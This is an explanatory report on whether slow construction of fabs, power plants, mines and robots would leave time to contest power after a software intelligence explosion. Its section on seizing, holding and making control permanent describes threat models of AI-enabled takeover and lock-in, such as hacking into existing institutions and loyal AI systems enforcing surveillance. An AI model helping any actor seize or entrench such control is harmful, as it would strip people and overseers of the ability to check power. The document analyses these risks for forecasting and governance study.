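# Whether industrial bottlenecks leave time to shape lasting arrangements after a software intelligence explosion

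## Why would physical power lag behind intelligence?

AI systems are software, which can improve within weeks. Power plants, chip factories, mines and robots take far longer to build. If AI became much better than people at nearly all mental work, there would probably be a period when machines could out-think everyone but most physical production still depended on human labor and existing equipment. Researchers who study the long-term effects of AI disagree about how long that period would last, and about whether governments, companies and the public could still use it to contest who holds power or would already be too late.

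### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, at a competitive cost. Definitions vary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) assumes a system that does every relevant task, whether mental or robotic, at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The difference matters here because a system that meets the first definition may be unable to do physical work such as laying bricks.

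Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive field. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify because it can only play chess, but a system that also outdid the best diplomats, chemists and engineers at their own work would.

A software intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI improves AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. For example, an AI might find a training method that needs half as much computing power. Its developer could then train a stronger successor in the same data centre, and the successor would find the next improvement sooner. An industrial explosion is self-reinforcing growth in physical production that starts once machines can build more machines without human labour. For example, a robot-run factory could make robots that build a second factory, and then both factories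 would make robots.

Lock-in is a state in which a set of values, an institution or a holder of power becomes very hard to change for a very long time. Under the definition used by Finnveden and colleagues, a very well-informed observer would see many possible long-run outcomes before lock-in and only a few with any real chance afterwards. Human extinction would count, as would a world government whose AI officials enforced one constitution for a million years. They argue that AGI would make something like that government technically feasible.

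The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Most leads are much smaller, such as the one the United States held from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs but couldn't stop the Soviet Union from building and testing its own. A state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disarm every rival in an afternoon with little harm to itself.

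### Three feedback loops

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965: a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, its own successors among them. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), split that idea into loops that run at different speeds. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

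In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and the techniques that developers apply after training, and the improved AI does the next round of research. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at chip designers such as Nvidia, chip manufacturers such as TSMC, and makers of chip-printing machines such as ASML. The same number of factories then turns out better chips, and AI running on those chips does better research. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the chip factories, so the number of chips grows too.

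| Loop | Main time lag | Rough chance that the loop accelerates on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new leading model; much less for fine-tuning | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to fit new technology into fabs, and many months to print a stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% |

A loop accelerates when doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. By these estimates, the slowest loop, in which robots build more robots, is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve robot design even slightly, output more than doubles. Software research may not accelerate, because each further improvement may take more work than the last. The estimates therefore suggest a physical build-up that starts late and slowly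 but doesn't easily stall. They leave out regulation and conflict, either of which could hold back any of the loops.

### Why the factories come later

Davidson and Hadshar extend the argument from chips to all physical production in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they offer as a rough research note. They give separate reasons why an industrial explosion would start later than an intelligence explosion and why it would be slower.

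Physical power starts growing later because machines will probably master physical work after mental work. AI research is a fairly narrow set of tasks done on computers, which avoids mechanical problems such as jams and leaks. It also produces documents, meeting notes and potentially screen recordings, from which a model can learn how people do the job. No comparable record exists of how pipefitters move their hands, and collecting one is expensive.

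The shortage of physical data may be the weakest part of the case. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat robot control as a matter of better algorithms and larger models, which a software explosion would supply. They also point out that simulation can often replace physical trials in robotics. If they are right, the shortage could shrink quickly, and the remaining delay would be the time it takes to make things.

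Construction time is a strong reason to expect physical power to lag behind intelligence. Once a developer has trained a powerful model, it can run millions of copies in parallel. Even with a perfect design for a humanoid robot, manufacturing millions of them would take years. A complex factory also takes longer to build from scratch than a model takes to train. Each cycle of industrial growth therefore includes a construction lag, the time between committing materials to a plant or machine and its first useful output.

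Davidson and Hadshar also compare how fast the technologies improve. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms every year or less, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double. Those ranges overlap, so the comparison is weak evidence by itself. The gap is wider when comparing growth in total training compute and robot numbers. Effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips, was doubling about every three months in early 2025, according to Forethought. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

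The lag applies to the early part of the industrial build-up. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers, for instance through phones with cameras and microphones, so some gains would arrive before capable robots did. They think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks.

Missing equipment also slows the research that would produce better equipment, since testing a new alloy or motor requires equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate this effect by modelling research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is cognitive labour and P is physical labour and capital, such as laboratories. They assume diminishing returns to total effort, so it has to rise about 21.5-fold to make technology advance ten times as fast. If P stays fixed, C must rise about 80-fold. That is far less than the growth they project for AI research capability, which is at least ten-billion-fold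 in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

But the formula assumes that thinking can substitute for laboratories without limit, and the conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. In a footnote, the authors try a more pessimistic version, in which progress rises only with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Ten million times as many researchers then increase progress only somewhat more than tenfold, and the authors concede that "the case no longer seems clear".

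### AI research automation in late 2026

AI has already begun to speed up its own development at at least one company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It reviewed internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models have improved on well-defined tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

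The factor of two is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), gives a range of about 1.3 to 3. Lorica reports 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

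Anthropic sets its own threshold for this kind of acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). To meet the threshold, the company must see, or expect to see, overall capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

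On 9 November 2026 Anthropic's system card for the new Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. The next day Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace rather than on observations of current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk.

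To double the pace of progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that the speed-up must be roughly tenfold. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding software improvements takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers also make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the new pace requires a still larger speed-up. Anthropic staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

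Self-reports are weak evidence, and the equal weighting is an assumption. Still, the calculation illustrates the larger problem on a small scale. Ten times the research labour produces about twice the progress because the number of chips hasn't grown with it.

### Two views of the lag

On one view, the lag gives the world years in which power can still be contested. A company or country might have superintelligence after the fast software phase and still depend on other people's fabs, power stations and mines. Those people can bargain, refuse to sell or build up their own AI. During this period, called the second window, people could still change the arrangements because no one yet has overwhelming material power.

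The geography of industry gives this view some support. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think a software explosion would most likely happen in the United States and could concentrate power in a single company. Once progress depends on better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence through their place in the supply chain. Once it depends on more factories, countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, also become involved. But taking part in the build-up doesn't guarantee any control over it. A mine owner, for example, could sell ore to the leader at a good price and still have no say.

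The opposing view holds that someone could settle the question of control during the software phase, before the industrial build-up. Armies, ministries, payment systems and a great deal of industry already exist, and a leader able to persuade, outmanoeuvre or hack its way into directing them would need no new factories to take control. Each plant built afterwards would strengthen whoever was already in charge, so a long build-up would not give everyone else a better chance to shape the outcome.

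The two sides mainly disagree about how far better thinking can command physical things that others own, so agreeing on every construction time would not settle their dispute. The length of the lag matters a great deal to the first view and much less to the second. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find two different futures fairly plausible. In one, a software explosion slows after roughly a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and the chip and factory loops take over, slowly at first, which would leave a long second window. In the other, the gain is a millionfold or more, and the resulting technology shortens the physical lags before software progress has noticeably slowed, so the second window might hardly open.

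### Seizing control, holding it and making it permanent

Seizing control means getting people and machines to obey one's orders rather than anyone else's. Plotters have done this in a day or two with existing soldiers and buildings. The argument that lasting arrangements would be settled early is strongest for seizures of power, because they require command of existing force and may require no new production.

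Keeping control against rivals and rebels takes a continuing supply of material power. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that already has uncontested economic and military dominance. They suggest it might stay dominant with only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a competitor of similar strength or leaving to settle space. Loyal AGI systems, far outnumbering people and any disloyal AI, would make this cheap. But Finnveden and colleagues assume the dominance, and the loyal systems run on chips and electricity that somebody has to produce. A group that seized power early in the build-up would have to hold it without most of that machinery, and industrial bottlenecks could hurt it badly.

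Permanent control has to outlast its founders, their enemies and their successors' changes of mind. Many rulers have held power without achieving this. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god but Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. Nazi Germany, the "Thousand-Year Reich", fell to foreign armies after 12 years. AI could prevent a failure like Akhenaten's, since an AI official need not age or die.

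Permanence can also be achieved in stages. Finnveden and colleagues describe a dominant actor that first secures enough stability for a few decades, then uses those decades to extend it to centuries. The lag is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a ruler who lacked the means of permanent control during the build-up would only have to stay in power until the factories supplied those means.

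## How long does it take to build fabs, power plants, mines and robots today?

How long the second window could last depends partly on how long it takes to build things, and published lead times are a poor guide to that. A utility may wait three years for a large power transformer that takes only about three months to make, so for most of the wait nobody is working on it.

Four kinds of delay make up a lead time. The order queue is the time before a supplier starts on an order. Permitting is the time it takes to get approvals from public authorities and resolve any lawsuits over them. Physical construction covers digging, pouring concrete and installing machines. Commissioning is the time between finishing a plant and getting full useful output from it. In a chip factory, engineers devote much of that time to yield learning, which means tracking down defects until most of the chips work.

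Better thinking affects each of these delays differently. Permitting has no physical minimum duration, and a government could waive permits overnight. But without a government willing to do that, even a company with brilliant AI has to wait for a court, or for a county board that meets once a month. A buyer can jump an order queue by paying more, but someone else then waits longer. The whole queue shrinks only if the supplier makes more, which usually means building another factory, so much of the wait for orders is construction time at the supplier.

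### Chips

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to high output. Three months later, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he gave five to seven years for a new generation of chips, which includes developing the manufacturing process. Building another copy of a working fab would take the shorter time, three to five years in total.

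Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, says a fab takes 19 months from the start of design to readiness for production in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. Design and permits take 8 months longer in the United States, where construction starts in month 14 instead of month 6. Construction then takes 24 months instead of 13. Taiwanese crews work around the clock, unlike American crews, and Taiwanese builders need fewer detailed drawings because they have done the job so often.

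Older averages show a much smaller gap between the United States and Taiwan. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, studied 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce reports that the average time from breaking ground to starting production was 682 days worldwide, 736 in the United States, 654 in Taiwan and 584 in Japan. The American average is nearly the same as Exyte's 24 months of construction, but the Taiwanese average is about eight months longer than Exyte's 13. Construction has apparently become faster in Taiwan but not in the United States, though the fabs differ in size and CSET and Exyte may count to different milestones. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* urges American governments at every level to prioritize regulatory support. That would mostly shorten the period before ground-breaking, which accounts for the smaller part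 of the gap.

A fab can take well over a year to reach volume production after its building is finished. The building for TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026. The company planned to start moving equipment in during the last quarter of that year and expects volume production in the second half of 2027, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*. TSMC can move faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another fab in the city of Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, as reported by Liu, in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. If TSMC keeps to that schedule, it will go from announcement to production in only 15 to 20 months, although some of the groundwork may have been done before the announcement.

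Yield learning is the hardest part to speed up. An advanced wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made, takes about three months to pass through the fab. An engineer who changes an early step may have to wait most of that time to see whether it helped. If a process needs five rounds of correction and each takes two months, the learning takes ten months, however fast anyone thinks between rounds. Superintelligent engineers might need only two rounds, because they would learn more from each test and could simulate others. They could also move test wafers to the front of the queue at each machine, but they would still have to make and inspect some wafers.

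Increasing production also takes time after a chip process works well enough to sell. TSMC's 2-nanometre process entered high-volume production at the end of 2025 with good yields. In the second quarter of 2026, it brought in 3% of the company's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for the 3-nanometre process, which had started three years before the 2-nanometre one.

Chipmakers can increase output somewhat without building new fabs. TSMC is converting machines from its 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre chips, and it keeps finding ways to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. AI could probably help with this sooner than with any other part of chipmaking, because the buildings, machines and power supply are already in place.

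A leading-edge fab also needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type at around 65 machines in 2026, with plans to raise it by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and possibly by another 30% in 2028, to about 110. At 30% a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months. Shipments can grow faster than that for a while, since ASML expected its 2026 shipments to exceed those of 2025 by more than 50%.

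Even so, demand will exceed supply in 2027 and 2028, and customers are eager to secure orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026). Fab owners therefore face a queue. TSMC says it foresees no bottleneck for its own expansion because it agrees capacity with toolmakers well in advance. A newcomer who suddenly wanted ten times as many machines would have no such agreement.

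In 2026, AI data centres' demand for memory chips grew faster than manufacturers could build capacity, leaving other buyers short. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity, according to Android Authority (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and shipments to fall about 14%. It also expects sales of phones under $200 to drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. TSMC reported that rising component prices were hurting demand for consumer devices, and TSMC's Wei told analysts he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin.

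New memory fabs will eventually ease the shortage, but in the meantime AI companies have outbid the makers of cheap phones for the output of existing fabs. A rich buyer can redirect current production within months, so the early part of an industrial build-up need not wait for new plants.

### Electricity

Developers of gas-fired power stations now wait years before construction can start. GE Vernova, one of three companies that make most of the world's large gas turbines, told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts. It planned to be producing about 20 gigawatts a year by mid-2026, so those orders and reservations would fill roughly four years of production at that rate. Once the turbines arrive, a large plant that also generates power from their exhaust heat takes about two to three years to build and test.

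The best-known fast build of this kind was in Egypt, where Siemens and two local partners built three power plants with a combined capacity of 14.4 gigawatts in 27.5 months, finishing in 2018. The Egyptian government wanted the plants urgently, and Siemens had turbines to sell.

Small gas turbines can be installed much faster than large power plants can be built. In 2024, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fitted out a data centre in an empty Memphis factory in 122 days. The grid couldn't yet supply enough power, so xAI parked gas turbines on trailers outside. These cost more to run than a large plant, which a buyer in a hurry may accept, and they drew complaints about pollution.

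Every large plant also needs transformers to connect it to the grid. In *Building the Future Transmission Grid*, the International Energy Agency (2025) reported waits of up to four years for the largest ones, and average waits almost twice as long as in 2021. Building one takes about three months in the factory, where workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, dry the insulation for days and test the finished unit. More trained winders and more of the special steel used in the core would shorten the queue, but training the workers and making the steel take time.

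Connecting a power plant to the grid often takes longer than building it. *Queued Up* (Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2024) reports that a typical American project completed in 2023 took nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008. Grid operators spend much of that time studying how each new plant would affect the network, and they often repeat the study when another project drops out. AI could do most of this desk work in hours. But if the network needs a new line, the developer must still wait for permits, transformers and construction.

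Solar farms and batteries take the least time to build. A large solar farm commonly takes around a year, and a battery can take less. In South Australia in 2017, Tesla had a 100-megawatt battery running within 100 days of signing the contract. Solar can also grow quickly on a national scale. China connected about 93 gigawatts in May 2025 alone, enough to produce roughly as much electricity over a year as a dozen large nuclear reactors. Developers were hurrying to beat a change in pricing rules on 1 June, and many of the farms had been under construction for months. But they were able to finish the work sooner to meet the deadline because the factories, crews and land were already available.

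Nuclear plants are among the slowest power plants to build. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a licence for two new reactors in 2008 and received it in 2012. The first reactor took just over ten years to build, from the first permanent concrete in March 2013 to commercial operation in July 2023. Chinese builders usually take five to seven years from first concrete. The builders of Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 connected it to the grid in 1996 after about 39 months, using large modules that they assembled before lifting them into place. Better planning could bring other projects closer to that record, but a reactor still needs very large steel forgings, which few companies can make, and operators have to raise its power in stages while they test it.

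An AI-run economy that needed power quickly would therefore probably build solar, batteries and small turbines first. The four-year turbine queue and the decade it took to build Vogtle matter less than they seem to, as long as there is enough land for the panels and factories can meet demand.

### Mines

Mines have the longest lead times in heavy industry, but most of that time passes before construction starts. In *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021), the International Energy Agency found that major mines opened between 2010 and 2019 had taken over 16 years on average from discovery to first production. Exploration and feasibility studies took more than 12 of those years and construction four to five. S&P Global (2024) put the average at almost 18 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2023, and at about 29 years for American mines.

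During the first 12 years, geologists drill holes, send samples to laboratories and work out how much metal is there. Permitting often runs alongside these studies, so the averages don't separate the two cleanly. Many projects also sit idle for years because the price of the metal is too low or the owner can't raise money. A sudden rise in demand would end this waiting even without any technical progress.

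Much of the delay at the Resolution Copper mine in Arizona came from political opposition, which better geological insight could not have resolved. Prospectors found the deposit, one of the largest in North America, in 1995. Thirty years later it still hadn't produced any copper, partly because the land is sacred to the San Carlos Apache, who have fought the mine alongside environmental groups.

The Kakula copper deposit in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was developed much faster. Ivanhoe Mines discovered it in 2016, and the company's joint venture produced the first copper concentrate in May 2021. The ore was rich, and the company had already explored another deposit nearby.

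AI could help considerably with exploration by choosing better places to drill and interpreting the results immediately. Mining could also expand for years without new discoveries, because companies already know of many deposits they haven't developed, and enlarging an existing mine is quicker than opening a new one. Expansion would still require removing the rock above the ore or tunneling down to it, then building a processing plant. The construction period of four to five years is a better starting estimate for a large expansion of metal supply than the 16-year average, and the Kakula mine suggests that construction can be faster.

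### Robots

Industrial robot manufacturing is an old industry that is growing fairly slowly. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new installations in 2024, more than half of them in China. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and that annual production doubles roughly every eight years. They wrote the study for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

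Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a tiny base. Epoch AI's study estimates that about 16,000 were made in 2025, with production doubling every six months. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* counts more than 20,000, up from fewer than 2,000 the year before. Only about a tenth of those went into real-world use, and buyers wanted the rest for research, data collection and entertainment. Since most demand was for these other purposes, the growth rate is weak evidence of how fast manufacturers could supply robots that do useful work.

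There is no full count of robot shipments for 2026 yet, but manufacturers would make about 64,000 this year if the six-month doubling held. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that Tesla told shareholders on 22 July that it was still installing the first production lines for its Optimus humanoid, and that it gave no number of units. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called Optimus the hardest product to scale up that the company has ever made.

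Denain and Rivière ask how many humanoid robots the world could make if they suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs. They suppose this happens at the end of 2027, when production might be around 200,000 a year, and that money is no longer a constraint. They estimate the production rate at the end of 2030 in two ways.

The first estimate uses past surges in demand. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Artillery shell output in the United States and Europe was flat until the war in Ukraine, then grew 1.7-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. Applying the same increase to humanoid robots gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Production could grow more slowly, though. Even with enormous government funding, the United States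 needed four years during the Second World War to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

The second way is to look for the parts that would run out first. Most parts are plentiful. For example, the world makes about seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Precision reducers are in the tightest supply. These are gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The study assumes that each humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so each type limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else buys any. More dexterous hands could require three or more times as many reducers per robot.

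Reducer makers can expand faster than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometres and need no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a 10- to 30-fold increase in output plausible if demand surges. Building robot factories adds another delay, usually 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so construction would take up much of 2028. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 times the factory space of Tesla's Texas plant, and perhaps 40,000 construction workers.

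Given these limits, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, especially with reducers.

The estimate is cautious in assuming that ordinary engineers and managers run everything and in leaving out robots that help to build robots. Superintelligent planners could presumably find substitutes for scarce reducers or design a robot that needs fewer. But the scenario also depends on unlimited demand and on buyers who trust the machines immediately.

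Even if the optimistic figures are right, the world would still depend on human physical labor for some time. Ten million humanoid robots would equal about 0.3% of a global workforce of more than 3.5 billion people, or perhaps 1% if each robot worked around the clock.

### How much could intelligence shorten?

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is the usual example of how fast a company can build a factory when nothing delays it. Tesla broke ground in January 2019 and started trial production eight months later. The often-quoted figure of 168 days counts working days from receiving the permits to finishing the plant, which is also about eight months. Local officials had removed obstacles, and Tesla was setting up a simpler version of a production line it already ran in California. Commissioning still added a few months, and the first customers received their cars at the end of December.

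Reusing existing buildings can save time where new construction is slow. Ford converted its Louisville plant from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months, according to Denain and Rivière. Retrofits like this could cut the Western delay for robot factories to nearly that of China.

These builders had experienced crews, a design that already worked, quick permits and priority with suppliers, but no superhuman help. Good AI managers could plausibly make such conditions more common, at least where governments cooperate, and that alone would cut many current lead times by half or more. Cutting the record times by a similar factor would be much harder.

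Waiting for concrete to cure adds weeks to a large project, so it can't explain why construction takes years. Engineers usually measure concrete's strength after 28 days, but crews can often build on it within a few days, and faster-setting mixes exist. The larger obstacle is the amount of work. A leading-edge fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour, according to Exyte. Matching Taiwan's 13 months would take 3,000 to 4,000 people on site around the clock. They have to install about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for power, gases, water and data. AI could tell each worker what to do next and prevent many mistakes, but until capable robots are plentiful, skilled people still have to do the installation, and their number limits how many such sites can run at once.

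Delays also add up along a supply chain. A company might build a humanoid factory in eight months but then be unable to get reducers. The reducer maker needs a new plant of its own, which needs grinding machines from another firm with a full order book. This is why Denain and Rivière can estimate that a single factory takes less than a year to build, yet expect it to take about three years to reach production of ten million humanoids a year. AI could plan all the steps at the start and order everything at once, so that the plants were built at the same time. It would help less where one plant has to be running before anyone can make the equipment for the next.

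The fastest times below come from favourable cases and mostly exclude queues. The last column lists work that would remain even if permits were instant, suppliers were ready and nobody made planning mistakes.

| What someone builds | Present time | Fastest demonstrated time | Irreducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab | 3 to 5 years, including the ramp | About 19 to 20 months in Taiwan, before the ramp | Installing some 2,000 machines; repeated test wafers, each taking up to about 3 months |
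| Large gas plant | 2 to 3 years, after a turbine queue of about 4 years | 27.5 months for three plants in Egypt | Casting and machining turbines; assembly and testing |
| Large transformer | Up to 4 years | About 3 months once factory work starts | Winding coils, drying insulation, testing |
| Solar farm or large battery | About a year, plus any wait for the grid | Under 100 days for a battery in South Australia | Making, shipping and wiring panels or cells |
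| Nuclear reactor | 5 to 10 years from first concrete | About 39 months in Japan | Heavy forgings, thick concrete structures, staged tests |
| Mine | 16 to 18 years from discovery, with 4 to 5 for construction | About 5 years from discovery, at Kakula | Drilling, removing rock or tunnelling, building the processing plant |
| Robot factory | 10 to 12 months in China; 2 years or more in most Western countries | 8 months to trial production, at Tesla's car factory in Shanghai | Installing and adjusting the production line |

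## How fast could an automated economy double?

How fast an economy can grow depends on how quickly a factory earns back its cost, not just on how long it takes to build. If a factory earns back its cost within months, its owners can keep starting new ones, and total output can double in less time than a single factory takes to build. But output hardly grows, however fast the builders work, if each factory barely covers its own wear and tear.

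The growth rate matters for the second window because it determines how much of an advantage a head start gives. A country two years behind an otherwise identical rival produces a quarter as much if output doubles every year, and a sixteenth as much if it doubles every six months.

### Input-output tables

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, cover the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

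An economy's maximum self-reproduction rate is the fastest rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it, and two sets of US government tables together provide enough data to do so. The Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the first set from a survey of businesses that the Census Bureau runs every five years. This takes so long that the latest detailed tables cover 2017. The second set gives the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

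A hypothetical economy has only steel mills and machine shops, and robots do all the work for free. It starts with 100 identical machines. Each year, a machine can either make four tonnes of steel in a mill or use four tonnes to build one new machine in a shop. A tenth of the machines wear out each year.

| Machines in mills | Machines in shops | Steel made (tonnes) | New machines | Growth after wear |
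|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 320 | 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 40% |
| 20 | 80 | 80 | 20 | 10% |

Growth is fastest, at a rate of 0.4 a year, when the machines are split evenly between the mills and the shops. Putting more in the mills leaves steel unused, and putting more in the shops leaves them short of steel. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by the growth rate gives a doubling time of about 1.7 years. If the machines ran for twice as many hours and wore out no faster, they would build 100 new machines a year instead of 50, and the growth rate would rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

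For a real economy, the same calculation needs an equation with one row for each good:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists how much each industry produces. Per unit of output, A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the goods it needs to replace worn-out equipment, and B the stock of equipment and buildings it needs. The equation requires everything produced to go into materials, replacements or new capacity. The largest g that satisfies it with no negative outputs is the maximum growth rate, and the corresponding x is the mix of industries that can sustain that rate. In the example, the row for machines becomes x = (0.1 + g) × 2x, because each machine built per year requires one machine in a shop and another in a mill, so g = 0.4.

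### Growth with today's production methods

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder solves this equation for 398 American industries. He keeps the production methods of 2017, except that robots and computers replace all human workers. If plants run around the clock, with realistic pauses for maintenance, the economy grows at a rate of about 0.79 a year and doubles in under 11 months. At current operating hours, the rate is 0.56 and the economy doubles in 15 months.

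A crude check gives a figure similar to Binder's, even though such growth seems implausibly fast next to a world economy that takes more than 20 years to double. American GDP was about $19.5 trillion in 2017, and Binder counts about $34 trillion of productive capital, including roads and water systems. If people consumed nothing and all of GDP went into new capital, the stock would grow by about 57% a year before wear and tear. Binder's rate for present operating hours, if labour cost nothing, is 0.61. The check is too generous in one way, since services such as haircuts can't be turned into machines. But it shows that most of the speed comes from reinvestment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. They have little reason to invest more today, because a country that built twice as many factories would have no one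 to staff the extra ones.

The table gives Binder's results for round-the-clock operation. Each row changes only what it names, except the last two, which build on each other.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computing at the expected cost | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | 0.46 | 18 months |
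| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need 10 times the capital | 0.77 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas wells need 5 times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four-hour batteries replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
| All mining needs twice the capital, and construction takes time | 0.59 | 14 months |
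| The same, with some output consumed | 0.32 | 26 months |

Replacing workers costs little in the central case because the machines pay for themselves quickly. Binder assumes a robot body costs $30,000. A robot working around the clock works as many hours as about four full-time employees. At $30 an hour, that labor is worth roughly $260,000 a year, so the robot earns back its price in six weeks. Robots that can do this don't exist yet at that price. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, but capable full-sized machines cost far more, and Tesla's $20,000 price for Optimus is only a target.

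The robots also need computing power. Binder uses an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that 10^15 operations a second would plausibly match a human brain. At that level, a server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers.

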